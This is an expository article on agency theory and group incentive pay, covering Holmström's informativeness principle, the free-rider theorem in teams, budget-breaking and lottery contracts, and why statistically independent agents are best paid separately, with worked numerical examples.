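# Group incentive pay in agency theory: technological links, common productivity shocks and the case of independent agents

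## What it means to tie one person's pay to another's results

Agency theory is the branch of economics that studies delegated work. A principal wants something done and designs a pay contract. An agent accepts the contract and chooses an action, usually called effort, that he finds burdensome and the principal cannot see. The agent might be an employee working for a manager, a lawyer working for a client, or a chief executive working for a board. The principal can therefore base pay only on results, which also depend on luck. This creates an incentive problem called moral hazard.

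A principal with several agents can pay each of them for his own results alone, or she can make one agent's pay depend on another's results. The second arrangement is called group incentive pay. Examples include a bonus shared by a sales team and a prize for the best salesperson of the week. Much of the theory of when group incentive pay is worthwhile goes back to two papers by the economist Bengt Holmström, from 1979 and 1982.

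### Why hidden effort costs the principal money

Anna and Ben sell for the same company in separate territories. Their manager sees their monthly sales figures but not how many calls they make or how well they prepare. Preparation is tiresome, and Anna earns the same on a fixed salary whether she prepares or not. A commission gives her a reason to prepare, but it also makes her income depend on things outside her control, such as the bankruptcy of a large customer.

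Hidden effort alone need not make the principal worse off. Holmström, in his Nobel lecture *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), lists three cases in which the principal does as well as if she could enforce effort directly. If luck does not affect sales, she can infer effort from them exactly. If some bad results never happen to an agent who works, she can punish those results severely without putting a diligent agent at risk. If the agent is risk-neutral, meaning that he cares only about his average income, she can in effect rent him the job. He pays her a fixed fee, keeps the proceeds and bears the full consequences of his own effort.

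Renting out the job works only if the agent is willing and able to bear losses. Models of moral hazard therefore assume that the agent is risk-averse, limited in the losses he can bear, or both. A risk-averse agent will accept pay that depends heavily on luck only if the principal compensates him for the risk, so she has to trade off incentives against insurance. The early papers of the 1970s assume risk aversion.

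The other friction is limited liability, which means that wages cannot fall below a floor, usually zero. The principal cannot fine the agent for failure, so she has to motivate him with rewards alone, and on average these exceed his cost of effort. What he gets beyond that cost and his outside option is his rent. In *Should They Compete or Should They Cooperate?*, a survey of models with several agents, Fleckinger, Martimort and Roux (2024) mostly assume limited liability because the algebra is easier. They argue that little is lost, since both frictions restrict how far pay can vary. The difference that matters for group pay is that pure noise in a wage is expensive for the principal when the agent is risk-averse and free when he is risk-neutral.

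### Individual, joint and relative pay

If each agent either succeeds (H, for high output) or fails (L, for low output), a contract for one agent consists of four wages. His wage is w(H, L) when he succeeds and his colleague fails, with his own result always listed first.

- Under independent performance evaluation (IPE) the colleague's result makes no difference: w(H, H) = w(H, L) and w(L, H) = w(L, L).
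- Under joint performance evaluation (JPE) the agent gains from his colleague's success: w(H, H) ≥ w(H, L) and w(L, H) ≥ w(L, L), with at least one strict inequality.
- Under relative performance evaluation (RPE) he loses from it: both inequalities run the other way, again with at least one of them strict.

The typology comes from Che and Yoo (2001), in *Optimal Incentives for Teams*. Kambhampati, in *Robust performance evaluation of independent agents*, extends it to any number of agents and output levels. Fleckinger and colleagues write "collective" where the other two write "joint". A simple contract of each kind looks like this:

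| Own result, colleague's result | IPE: individual bonus b | JPE: team bonus B | RPE: tournament with prize W |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success, success | b | B | W/2 on average (a coin decides) |
| Success, failure | b | 0 | W |
| Failure, success | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Failure, failure | 0 | 0 | W/2 on average (a coin decides) |

Li and Yang (2018), in *Optimal Incentive Contract with Endogenous Monitoring Technology*, define a group incentive contract as any contract that is not purely individual. The term therefore covers both team bonuses, which make Anna want Ben to succeed, and tournaments, such as a prize for the better seller, which make her want him to fail. An argument that some condition favours group pay is incomplete unless it shows which of the two the condition favours. Some contracts fit none of the three definitions, such as one in which an agent's wage rises with a colleague's success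 when the agent succeeds but falls with it when the agent fails.

### Two ways in which results can depend on each other

Let y₁ and y₂ be the outputs of two agents and a₁ and a₂ their actions. Output is partly random, so an action determines only the probabilities of different outputs.

A technological link exists when one agent's action changes the probability distribution of the other's output. Formally, P(y₁ | a₁, a₂) varies with a₂. Fleckinger and colleagues give the example of two retailers who sell different products from the same manufacturer. One retailer's promotional effort brings customers to the other if the products are complements and takes them away if they are substitutes.

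A common productivity shock is a random influence on both agents that makes their outputs correlated even when their actions are fixed. Formally, P(y₁, y₂ | a₁, a₂) differs from P(y₁ | a₁, a₂) · P(y₂ | a₁, a₂). The standard example is traders whose results depend on the same stock index. If each trader succeeds 80% of the time and their results are independent, both succeed 64% of the time. A shared index makes them succeed together and fail together more often, while each still succeeds 80% of the time. If two salespeople's figures rise together only because both worked harder in December, they have not had a common shock, because their actions changed.

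Both dependencies can be present at once. When one waiter clears tables quickly, his colleague on the same shift can seat more guests, and a rainy evening empties the room for both of them. Both can also be absent, as with two salespeople in distant towns who sell to unrelated customers in markets that do not move together. Li and Yang call such agents technologically independent. The joint distribution of their outputs is then a product in which each factor depends on one agent's action only:

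P(y₁, y₂ | a₁, a₂) = P₁(y₁ | a₁) · P₂(y₂ | a₂).

Li and Yang call agents technologically independent when there is neither a link between them nor a common shock. Fleckinger and colleagues use "technological" only for links and call correlation "informational". Two traders whose results depend on the same index therefore have no technological externality by Fleckinger and colleagues' definition, but they are not technologically independent by Li and Yang's.

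### What a result reveals about effort

Whether a colleague's output belongs in an agent's contract depends on the likelihood ratio. For any result x, it is the probability of x if the agent works divided by the probability of x if he shirks. A ratio above 1 is evidence of work, and a ratio below 1 is evidence of shirking. When the agent is risk-averse and has only these two actions, the best contract s(x) that gets him to work satisfies the following equation, which Holmström derives in the lecture:

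1/u′(s(x)) = λ + μ · [1 − P(x | shirk)/P(x | work)].

Here u is the agent's utility from money and u′ the extra utility from a little more of it. Since u′ falls as he gets richer, the left side rises with pay. The positive constants λ and μ reflect the two constraints on the principal, that the agent must want the job and must want to work in it. On the right, only the likelihood ratio varies with the result, so pay depends on the result only through that ratio and rises with it. Pay is above a flat wage where the evidence favours work and below it where the evidence favours shirking.

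Holmström finds this surprising, because the principal in the model designed the contract so that the agent would work, knows that he does, and so has nothing to infer. The ratio matters because it determines how much incentive she gets per dollar spent. A dollar promised for result x costs her P(x | work) on average and adds P(x | work) − P(x | shirk) to the agent's gain from working. The bracket in the equation is the second quantity divided by the first, which Fleckinger and colleagues call incentive efficiency.

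Now let the principal observe a second signal y besides x. Holmström, in *Moral hazard and observability* (1979), proved that y is valuable if and only if it is informative about the agent's action, given what x already reveals. This is the informativeness principle, part of which Shavell proved independently. A signal is worthless exactly when, for every action a,

P(x, y | a) = g(x | a) · h(y | x).

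The first factor is the probability of x given the action. The second is the probability of y given x, which does not depend on the action. So once the principal knows x, y gives no further information about what the agent did. The likelihood ratio of the pair (x, y) is the same as that of x alone, and a wage that varied with y would only expose the agent to noise. If the formula does not hold, a contract that uses y can make both parties better off, however noisy y is.

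Accident insurance is one case where the formula holds. If precautions affect whether a burglary happens but not how much the burglars take, the size of the loss gives no further information about the precautions. A risk-neutral insurer should then charge a fixed deductible and cover the rest. The 1979 paper illustrates a valuable signal with a repairman whose care determines how long a machine is likely to run, though a component outside his control can also fail. If the principal can find out which component failed, she should pay him more for the same running time when the fault lay outside his control.

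The repairman's case is the one that carries over to groups. The failed component measures his luck rather than his care, and knowing his luck makes his result easier to interpret. As Holmström points out in the lecture, a colleague's output can also help if the same luck affected both of them. However, the principle does not determine how much a signal is worth. *Comparisons of Experiments in Moral Hazard Problems* (2025) makes explicit that the principle compares a set of signals only with the same set plus some extra ones, so it does not rank two rival measures of performance.

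### Two agents in numbers

In a simple example, two risk-neutral agents have limited liability, so no wage can fall below zero. Each succeeds with probability 0.8 if he works and 0.4 if he shirks. Work costs him 0.2, and his outside option is worth zero. The likelihood ratio of working to shirking is 0.8/0.4 = 2 for a success and 0.2/0.6 = 1/3 for a failure.

Suppose the principal wants both of them to work and uses IPE. She should pay nothing for failure, since money paid for failure costs her something and makes shirking more attractive. For success she pays a bonus b. An agent who works expects 0.8b − 0.2, and one who shirks expects 0.4b. He works if

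0.8b − 0.2 ≥ 0.4b, that is, if b ≥ 0.2/(0.8 − 0.4) = 0.5.

The smallest bonus that induces work is therefore 0.5. Each agent's expected pay is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, and subtracting the 0.2 cost of effort leaves him a rent of 0.2. In general, if the probability of success is p₁ with work and p₀ with shirking, and effort costs c, the bonus is c/(p₁ − p₀) and the rent is p₀c/(p₁ − p₀). The rent equals the agent's expected pay if he shirks, here 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2.

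The agent earns more than the cost of his effort only because of the wage floor. If the principal could impose fines, she could pay 0.3 for success and charge 0.2 for failure. The agent would still work, because the gap would still be 0.5, but his expected pay would be 0.8 × 0.3 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.2, exactly the cost of his effort. No contract that linked the agents could improve on that, so group pay can help the principal only when separate contracts cannot bring expected pay down to the cost of effort.

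The rent also affects how much work gets done. Suppose a success is worth v to the principal. Effort raises the chance of success by 0.4 and costs the agent 0.2, so it is worth having whenever v exceeds 0.5. But under IPE the principal has to pay 0.4 for it, so she wants it only if v exceeds 1. When v is between 0.5 and 1, she forgoes effort that is worth more than it costs. Lowering the rent would shrink that range, which gives her a reason to look for better contracts, including ones that use the other agent's result.

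*The Informativeness Principle Under Limited Liability* (Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb, 2014) shows that only half of the informativeness principle holds when the agent is risk-neutral and has a wage floor, as here. An uninformative signal still has no value, but an informative one may have none either. In the paper's example, the signal helps to distinguish shirking from bad luck only after low output, where the likelihood ratio is 1/3 or 2/3 depending on the signal. After high output the ratio is 8/3 whatever the signal. The agent already gets zero for low output, so the principal cannot pay him less when the signal is bad, and she has no reason to pay him more when it is less bad. A signal helps only if it separates cases within the result that earns the bonus. For the two agents above, the colleague's output would therefore have to provide information about an agent's effort when that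 agent has succeeded.

The standard view of when to tie one agent's pay to another's results has changed little since Holmström's 1982 paper. *Rating Multiple Agents with Career Concerns* (2026) still cites that paper for the point that a peer's output is valuable insofar as it filters out common shocks. The other familiar reason to link pay is a technological link, meaning that one agent's action affects another's output. Where neither is present, the usual models lead to separate pay. Yet Rees and colleagues (2003) studied 3,795 salespeople at one company who worked alone, and Kambhampati reports that for 3,287 of them, pay rose with their group's sales as well as their own. The company may have made a mistake, or its salespeople may have depended on one another in ways that are hard to see from outside. But the case also raises the question of whether there is any reason to link agents'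 pay when they share neither a technological link nor a common shock.

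## Holmström's team model when only joint output can be measured

So far the principal could see what each agent produced, but in some work only the joint output can be measured. Suppose Anna and Ben pick fruit into one crate. Weighing the crate shows how much they picked together, but not how much each of them picked. Holmström's *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982) begins with this kind of work and turns to agents with separately observed outputs in its second half.

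Holmström first shows that a team that divides its whole output among its members cannot get all of them to work efficiently. This holds even without risk aversion, a wage floor or randomness in output. Without randomness, the principal could infer a single agent's effort from output, but with two agents the principal learns only what they produced together.

### The free-rider theorem

Border (2004), in *Moral hazard in teams*, a set of lecture notes that fills gaps in the original proof, states the model as follows. Each of n > 1 agents chooses an effort aᵢ ≥ 0 at a cost vᵢ(aᵢ), and together they produce output worth x(a₁, …, aₙ). Each agent cares about his money minus his cost of effort. Since only x is visible, agent i's pay can depend only on x, so it is some function sᵢ(x). The team shares out everything it produces, a requirement called budget balance:

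s₁(x) + … + sₙ(x) = x for every x.

A share may be negative, which amounts to a fine.

Efforts are efficient when they maximise output minus the total cost of effort. At that point the last bit of each agent's effort adds as much to output as it costs him:

∂x/∂aᵢ = vᵢ′(aᵢ) for every i.

Agent i, however, maximises his own pay minus his own cost, taking the others' efforts as given. If his pay varies smoothly with output, he stops where

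sᵢ′(x) · ∂x/∂aᵢ = vᵢ′(aᵢ).

The two conditions agree only if sᵢ′(x) = 1, so that agent i receives all of any extra dollar the team earns. This must hold for every agent, but the shares add up to x, so their slopes add up to 1, and two agents cannot each receive all of the same dollar. The intuition, as Rasmusen (1987) explains in *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams*, is that the shirker enjoys all of his saved effort, while everyone shares the lost output.

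In the orchard, let x = a₁ + a₂ and let effort a cost a²/2. An extra unit of effort adds 1 to output and costs a, so each picker should choose a = 1. Output is then 2, the total cost of effort is 1 and the surplus is 1. If they split the crate equally, each maximises (a₁ + a₂)/2 − aᵢ²/2 and chooses a = 1/2. Output falls to 1, effort costs 1/8 each, and the surplus is 3/4. Unequal fractions reduce the surplus further. If Anna gets a fraction k, she works k and Ben works 1 − k, so output is still 1 but the total cost of effort is higher. The loss grows with the size of the team. Ten pickers with a tenth each would work 1/10 each and produce 1 instead of 10, for a surplus of 0.95 instead of 5.

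Border calls the argument from slopes a "fake proof" because it covers only smooth sharing rules. Budget-balanced rules under which pay drops suddenly at some level of output also fail. Suppose some rule got both pickers to work at 1, and let one of them cut his effort by a small amount ε. Output falls from 2 to 2 − ε, and he saves 1/2 − (1 − ε)²/2 = ε − ε²/2. To deter him, his pay at 2 − ε must be lower by at least that much. But no one can tell from an output of 2 − ε who slacked, so the other picker's pay must fall by at least that much too. Together they must lose at least 2ε − ε², which is more than ε whenever ε is below 1. Under budget balance they lose exactly ε, so no budget-balanced rule can get both to work at 1. Border's general proof has the same structure. At efficient efforts, an agent who causes a small shortfall in output saves about that amount in effort, so deterring all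 n agents requires cutting total pay by about n times the shortfall.

The proof needs small shortfalls to be possible. Suppose each picker can only work at 1, at a cost of c, or stay at home. Both should work whenever c is below 1. To keep both at work, the contract must cut each one's pay by at least c when output drops from 2 to 1, and the total cut available is 1. Equal sharing therefore succeeds if c is at most 1/2, and no balanced rule succeeds if c is higher. Legros and Matthews found the general condition, which Miller (1997), in *Efficiency in Partnerships with Joint Monitoring*, restates. For each output y, let aᵢ(y) be the effort with which agent i could bring about y on his own while the others work efficiently at a*. A balanced budget with bounded penalties is compatible with efficiency if and only if, for every such y,

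y − Σvᵢ(aᵢ(y)) ≤ x(a*) − Σvᵢ(aᵢ*).

As Miller notes, this fails in most of the well-behaved settings that economists use, because differentiable output and costs are enough to violate it.

### Breaking the budget

The team can reach efficient effort if it is willing to give up some output. In Border's example, a contract pays each agent a bonus if output reaches the efficient level and nothing otherwise. Each bonus exceeds the agent's cost of efficient effort, and the bonuses add up to less than the output. In the orchard, each picker might get 0.9 if the crate reaches 2. If Anna expects Ben to work at 1, she nets 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 by doing the same, and any lower effort leaves her with zero at best. A third party, known as a budget breaker, takes the remaining 0.2 and would take the whole crate if the pickers missed the target.

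A contract without a jump can also induce efficient effort if it pays each picker an extra dollar for every extra dollar of output. One such contract pays each picker x − 1. Anna then maximises a₁ + a₂ − 1 − a₁²/2 and chooses 1, as does Ben. The pickers receive 2(x − 1) in total, so the third party gets 2 − x, which is zero when both choose 1 and rises by a dollar for every dollar that output falls below 2. If weather made the harvest vary around a₁ + a₂, risk-neutral pickers would still choose 1 under this contract, provided they could pay the third party when x fell below 1. Under the bonus contract, a bad season could leave a hard-working team with no income.

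The third party is necessary because a team cannot credibly threaten to throw away its own output. As Rasmusen explains, once output is low, all the members would like to abandon the contract and share the output. An outsider who is entitled to the output will refuse. Holmström therefore saw a new role for the principal: running incentive schemes that do not balance the budget. He concluded that firms in which ownership and labour are partly separate should have an advantage over partnerships.

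Alchian and Demsetz argued in 1972 that firms exist because a team needs someone to monitor its members, and that this monitor keeps the profit as a reward. In Holmström's model, the owner does not need to monitor anyone. Lindau Nobel Laureate Meetings' *Bengt Holmström and the Black Box of the Firm* makes this point about shareholders, who are useful simply because they can take whatever the team does not receive. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Oliver Hart and Bengt Holmström* (2016), the background paper to their Nobel prize, adds that the model gives a firm a reason to seek outside finance.

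Rasmusen points out that this arrangement gives the person who collects when the team fails an interest in its failure. Under the bonus contract above, the third party earns 0.2 if the pickers reach the target and almost 2 if they just miss it. She could offer Anna 1 to stop slightly short. Anna would be better off by about 0.1, the third party would keep almost 1, and Ben would be paid nothing for his work.

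The contract also doesn't guarantee that the team will work. If Anna expects Ben to stay at home, she would have to pick 2 by herself, at a cost of 2, to earn 0.9. She therefore stays at home too, so it is an equilibrium for both to do nothing. An uneven split in which Anna works 1.2 and Ben 0.8 is also an equilibrium. Rasmusen notes that his own contracts, which keep the budget balanced, share this weakness.

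### Keeping the budget balanced

Rasmusen's main point is that Holmström's theorem depends on agents being risk-neutral. In most of agency theory, risk aversion is an obstacle to efficient effort. Here it can help, because a lottery punishes a risk-averse agent even when the team keeps all the money.

Suppose three partners should produce 3 and share it equally, and none of them can be made to pay more than 1. Under what Rasmusen calls a scapegoat contract, if output falls short, one partner chosen at random pays 1 and the other two split the output and his fine. If output is only just short of 3, they get about 2 each. Under a "massacre" contract, two partners pay 1 each and the third gets about 5. Either lottery is worth about 1 on average, the same as an equal share, so a risk-neutral partner would not mind it. A risk-averse partner would prefer the equal share, and would dislike the massacre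 more than the scapegoat contract because its payoffs are further apart. Rasmusen proves that an efficient balanced contract exists if the partners are risk-averse enough or have enough to lose, and that, for identical partners, the massacre contract works whenever any balanced contract does.

The lottery also has a credibility problem, because after a shortfall but before the draw, every partner would rather cancel it. Rasmusen suggests drawing the lots after the partners have chosen their efforts but before anyone knows the output. A partner who has worked expects no shortfall and has no reason to object, so an objection would identify a shirker. A more serious weakness, as he concedes, is that his model leaves out luck in production. If output were sometimes low even though everyone had worked, the massacre contract would punish partners who had not shirked, and the milder scapegoat contract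 might be better. He cites Nalebuff and Stiglitz, who found that in large tournaments with production uncertainty it is better to punish the loser than to reward the winner. *Efficient Inequity–Averse Teams* finds that random punishment also works on agents who dislike inequality strongly enough.

With risk-neutral agents, a balanced contract can still come close to efficiency. Miller reports that Legros and Matthews achieved this by having agents randomise their efforts. In the orchard, Anna could work at 1 on 99 days out of 100 and stay at home on the other, without Ben knowing which day it is. If the crate weighs less than 1, Ben must have slacked, since Anna's absence alone cannot bring it below 1. Under the contract, he then pays Anna a fine. On all other days Anna gets (x − 1)²/2, which exactly covers her effort and leaves her indifferent about how much to do, and Ben gets the rest.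 The average surplus is 0.995. But Ben would gain 1/4 by halving his effort on a day when Anna is working, and he risks the fine on only one day in a hundred, so the fine has to be about 24 to deter him. That is twelve times their joint output on a day when both work, and it roughly doubles if Anna halves her absences. Miller points out that, in general, the penalties grow without limit as the outcome approaches full efficiency.

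These difficulties ease once the team has some way of telling who is innocent. A balanced contract must pay every fine to somebody, and the money does no harm if it goes to a member who certainly did not cause the shortfall. Battaglini (2006), in *Joint production in teams*, determined how many measures of output this takes. If agent i chooses effort in dᵢ dimensions (a baker's speed and care would be two) and the team's output has m measures, then efficiency, a balanced budget and limited liability are generically compatible if and only if

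(d₁ + … + dₙ)/(n − 1) < m.

"Generically" means except in coincidental cases. If each agent has one dimension of effort, the left side is n/(n − 1). This is always greater than 1, so a single measure is never enough, which agrees with Holmström's result. Two measures are enough for three or more agents, but two agents need three measures.

These numbers have a geometric explanation. With two measures, output is a point in a plane, and the points that one agent could bring about by slacking alone form a curve. All the agents' curves pass through the efficient output. Two curves may well cross somewhere else too, and either agent could be responsible for output at that crossing. Three curves would meet at another point only by coincidence, so at least one of three agents can always be ruled out. With two agents and a third measure, the curves lie in three-dimensional space, where they generally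 meet only at the efficient output. Battaglini also shows that, under a weak further condition, the efficient outcome is the only pure-strategy equilibrium that survives when groups of agents can coordinate their deviations.

Reports from a partner who observes a colleague can replace extra performance measures. Miller considers a partner who sees what at least one other partner does and reports on it. With three or more partners, this is enough for efficiency with a balanced budget and limited liability. When output is low, a bad report leaves the observed partner with nothing and gives money to the unobserved partner, while a good report does the reverse. The observer's own share depends only slightly on the report, in a way that rewards honesty. With two partners the scheme fails, because any fine goes to the observer, who could slack and blame the other.

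Even a rough ranking of the partners by effort can help. *How to share it out* (2017) derives a rule that divides the entire output by such a ranking and still leads to efficient effort, so the partners in effect compete for shares. *Information Sharing and Moral Hazard in Teams* (2017) notes that partners can also manage without an outsider if they work together repeatedly and keep each other honest through bonuses that everyone has an interest in honouring.

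### A separate reason for group pay

Pay is collective here only because nobody can observe what each agent produced. The orchard has no technological link between the pickers and no common productivity shock. Each picker's output depends only on his or her own effort, and the crate holds the sum. If Anna and Ben each had a crate, each could keep what they picked. Anna would maximise a₁ − a₁²/2 and choose 1, Ben would do the same, and their pay would add up to x. Separate crates would remove the free-rider problem without a budget breaker, a lottery or a fine.

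The definitions of the three kinds of contract lead to the same conclusion. Suppose two agents, Anna and Ben, each either succeed or fail, and the principal sees only the number of successes. She cannot tell "Anna succeeded and Ben failed" from the reverse, so any contract must have w(H, L) = w(L, H). If each agent's wage also had to ignore the other's result, as IPE requires, all four wages would be equal, and each agent would earn a fixed salary. To give any incentives, she has to use group pay.

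This need not cost her anything. In the earlier example, where each agent succeeds with probability 0.8 if he works and 0.4 if he shirks, she can pay each a bonus B only when both succeed. If his colleague works, an agent earns the bonus with probability 0.64 by working and 0.32 by shirking. Effort costs 0.2, so B must be at least 0.2/0.32 = 0.625. His expected pay is 0.64 × 0.625 = 0.4, the same as with separate bonuses. *Monitoring Teams* credits Holmström's 1982 paper with the general point that, with risk-neutral agents, it can make no difference whether the principal observes individual or team performance. If the agents were risk-averse, she would have to compensate each for depending on the other's luck.

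In practice, measuring each person's output is more often expensive than impossible, and the expense can be a reason for group pay. But Holmström's team model cannot explain the pay of the salespeople Rees and colleagues studied, since the company must have known what each one sold.

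## Why independent agents should be paid separately

A company that knows what each salesperson sold can choose between individual and group pay, and the second half of Holmström's 1982 paper is about this choice. Its benchmark result is that each agent's best contract depends on his own output alone if the principal sees each agent's output and the outputs are statistically independent, with neither a technological link nor a common shock between the agents. Most of the salespeople Rees and colleagues studied had joint pay. As Kambhampati points out, under the standard model individual pay would be best for them if their luck was unrelated, and relative pay would usually be best if it was shared.

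The result applies to both tournaments and team bonuses. If two salespeople's results are independent, individual commissions can get the same work out of them as a prize for the better one, at no greater cost, and at a lower cost if they dislike risk. The prize may well make both work harder than a fixed salary would, but so can the commissions. Holmström concluded that comparing agents is useful only for extracting information and that "competition per se is worthless". Hart and Holmström's survey *The Theory of Contracts* (1987) likewise calls relative evaluation "useless at best" when the agents' technologies are statistically unrelated.

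In *Optimal Incentive Schemes with Many Agents*, Mookherjee (1984) derived necessary and sufficient conditions for independent contracts to be optimal. He extended a model by Grossman and Hart in which the principal solves her problem in two steps. For each pair of actions, she first finds the cheapest contracts that would get the agents to take that pair. She then chooses the pair that is worth most to her after she pays the agents. The theorem below concerns the first step.

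### The theorem and its proof

Let Anna and Ben produce outputs y₁ and y₂ by taking actions a₁ and a₂. The principal is risk-neutral and sees both outputs, whose joint distribution is P₁(y₁ | a₁) · P₂(y₂ | a₂). Each agent's utility is u(w) − c(a), where w is the wage and c(a) the cost of the action. Both agents are risk-averse, so u rises with the wage at a decreasing rate.

Take any contracts under which some pair of actions (ā₁, ā₂) is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither agent would gain by changing action while the other's stays the same. The theorem is that the principal can replace them with independent contracts under which

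- the same pair of actions is an equilibrium,
- each agent has the same expected utility as before, and
- expected pay is no higher, and is strictly lower if either agent's wage used to vary with the other's output.

The proof swaps each risky wage for a safe one. Suppose Anna's original wage is w(y₁, y₂). For each level of her own output, average her utility from the wage over Ben's possible outputs, assuming that he takes his equilibrium action:

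U(y₁) = Σ P₂(y₂ | ā₂) · u(w(y₁, y₂)), summed over y₂.

Let s(y₁) be the fixed wage that gives Anna this utility, so u(s(y₁)) = U(y₁). The new contract pays her s(y₁) whatever Ben produces.

Under the old contract, Anna's expected utility from any action a₁ was

Σ P₁(y₁ | a₁) · [Σ P₂(y₂ | ā₂) · u(w(y₁, y₂))] − c(a₁),

where the outer sum runs over her own outputs and the inner sum over Ben's. The expression in square brackets is U(y₁), which equals u(s(y₁)). Anna's expected utility is therefore the same under both contracts. This is true for every action she might take, so ā₁ is still her best choice and the job is worth as much to her as before.

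The new contract is cheaper because a risk-averse person will accept a lower average income to avoid risk. If w(y₁, y₂) varied with Ben's output, the wage s(y₁) is lower than the average of the wages it replaces; otherwise the two are equal. The principal can make the same replacement for Ben, which completes the proof.

The new contract also satisfies any wage floor that the old one did, because each safe wage lies between the lowest and highest of the wages it replaces. Anna also no longer has to predict what Ben will do. Under the old contract, ā₁ was her best action if Ben chose ā₂, but perhaps not otherwise. Under the new one, his choice doesn't affect her pay, so ā₁ is best for her whatever he does.

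The term in square brackets requires independence because the probabilities of Ben's outputs must not change when Anna changes her action. With a technological link, her effort would change them directly. With a common shock, if Anna succeeds without working, conditions were probably good, and Ben has probably succeeded too. Among the cases in which Anna succeeds, Ben's success is therefore more likely if she shirked than if she worked. A safe wage equivalent to the risky one if Anna works would then not be equivalent if she shirks.

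The theorem holds even if the principal does not value the two outputs separately. Suppose a manufacturer needs an engine from Anna and a gearbox from Ben, and neither is worth anything without the other. Each agent's chance of success still depends only on their own effort. As long as the manufacturer can test the engine and the gearbox separately, their joint value affects whether it wants both agents to work, but not the cheapest way to get them to do so. Fleckinger and colleagues make the general point that the cheapest contracts for a given pair of efforts do not depend on the form of the principal's benefit.

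### What the noise costs

To see how large the saving is, suppose an agent's utility from a wage w is √w. As before, he succeeds with probability 0.8 if he works and 0.4 if he shirks. The 0.2 he loses by working is now measured in utility. He can get a utility of 1 elsewhere.

Under separate pay, the contract must give him utility u_H after success and a lower utility u_L after failure. He works only if 0.4(u_H − u_L) is at least 0.2, so the gap must be at least 0.5. He takes the job only if 0.8u_H + 0.2u_L − 0.2 is at least 1. The cheapest contract meets both conditions exactly, which gives u_H = 1.3 and u_L = 0.8. The wages are the squares of these numbers, 1.69 and 0.64, and the expected wage is 0.8 × 1.69 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 1.48.

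The agent's pay could also depend on the result of a colleague who works, so that his utility rises by 0.1 when the colleague succeeds and falls by 0.4 when the colleague fails. The average change is 0.8 × 0.1 − 0.2 × 0.4 = 0 whether or not the agent works, so his incentives and the value of the job are unchanged, but the expected wage rises to 1.52. The expected wage is also 1.52 if the signs are reversed, so that he loses when the colleague succeeds.

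| Own result, colleague's result | Probability | Wage under separate pay | Wage if he gains from colleague's success | Wage if he loses from colleague's success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success, success | 0.64 | 1.69 | 1.96 | 1.44 |
| Success, failure | 0.16 | 1.69 | 0.81 | 2.89 |
| Failure, success | 0.16 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.49 |
| Failure, failure | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.16 | 1.44 |
| Expected wage | | 1.48 | 1.52 | 1.52 |

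Because the wage is the square of the utility it provides, the expected wage equals the square of average utility plus the variance of utility. All three contracts provide an average utility of 1.2, which would cost 1.44 if the principal could see effort and pay a fixed wage for it. Making pay depend on the agent's own result adds a variance of 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.5² = 0.04 and gives him a reason to work. Making it also depend on the colleague's result adds another 0.8 × 0.1² + 0.2 × 0.4² = 0.04 without inducing any more effort.

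The fourth column illustrates the replacement used in the proof. After his own success, the agent has a utility of 1.4 with probability 0.8 and 0.9 with probability 0.2, an average of 1.3. A sure wage of 1.69 would give him the same utility, but the linked contract costs 0.8 × 1.96 + 0.2 × 0.81 = 1.73 on average. After his own failure, a sure wage of 0.64 would give him the same utility as the linked contract, which costs 0.68 on average. The sure wage saves 0.04 in both cases.

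The contract in the fourth column pays 0.81 for a single success regardless of whose it was. A principal who could see only the number of successes could therefore use it, and it would be her best contract. In Holmström's equation for the best contract, the left side is 1/u′ = 2√w, so the agent's utility rises linearly with the bracket on the right, 1 − P(x | shirk)/P(x | work). That bracket is 0.5 for two successes, −0.75 for one and −2 for none. These values are equally spaced, and so are the corresponding utilities of 1.4, 0.9 and 0.4. With these risk-averse agents, not knowing whose success it was costs the principal 0.04 per agent, whereas with risk-neutral agents it cost her nothing.

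### When an agent's own output is enough

The proof holds even without full independence, as long as the probabilities of Ben's outputs do not depend on Anna's action once the principal knows Anna's output. This is the condition from Holmström's 1979 paper under which a second signal, here Ben's output, is worthless. Statisticians would call Anna's output a sufficient statistic for the pair of outputs.

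An agent's pay can be independent of another agent's results even when the two are linked. Suppose that each customer who buys from Anna recommends the firm to someone in Ben's territory. Her effort then raises his sales, which is a technological link, but only through her own sales, which the principal already sees. Ben's sales add no information about Anna's effort beyond what her own sales provide, so her pay should not depend on them. His pay may still have to depend on her sales, because they affect how hard it was for him to succeed.

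If each agent can only succeed or fail and there is no technological link, no such exception exists. Suppose Ben succeeds with probability q_H when Anna succeeds and q_L when she fails, and that neither probability depends on her effort. His overall chance of success is 0.8q_H + 0.2q_L if Anna works and 0.4q_H + 0.6q_L if she shirks. Without a link, her effort cannot change his overall chance of success, so the two expressions must be equal. This gives 0.4(q_H − q_L) = 0, so q_H = q_L and their results are independent. Any correlation in this setting therefore makes a colleague's result informative. Fleckinger and colleagues accordingly find that, with risk-averse agents, independent pay is optimal only when the correlation is zero.

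Hart and Holmström explain that the principal can ignore everything beyond a sufficient statistic however many actions the agent has, but that when he has many, some informative signals may also be worthless to her. They give the example of an agent who spreads his effort over a period and cares only about the total. Data on when he worked would reveal more about his behaviour, but the principal does not need it because she and the agent have no conflict over timing. Hart and Holmström guess that, in general, a signal is valuable when it concerns a choice on which the two sides' interests conflict. The case for paying independent agents separately is therefore firmer than the case for linking the pay of dependent ones.

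### Why risk neutrality leaves a tie

If the agents are risk-neutral, the replacement in the proof still works but saves nothing, because the safe wage equals the average of the wages it replaces. Independent pay is then one of many optimal schemes.

In the running example with risk-neutral agents and a wage floor of zero, an agent earns nothing when he fails. If his colleague works, he works too as long as

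0.8 · w(H, H) + 0.2 · w(H, L) ≥ 0.5.

The left side is his average pay after a success. He succeeds with probability 0.8, so any pair of wages that meets the condition with equality has an expected cost of 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. Such pairs include the separate bonus of 0.5, the earlier bonus of 0.625 for joint success, and a bonus of 2.5 paid only when the agent succeeds and his colleague fails, which happens 16% of the time. They cost the same because the colleague's probability cancels from the likelihood ratio, which is 0.64/0.32 = 2 for joint success and 0.16/0.08 = 2 for success alone. A dollar of expected pay therefore provides the same incentive whichever of the two results it rewards.

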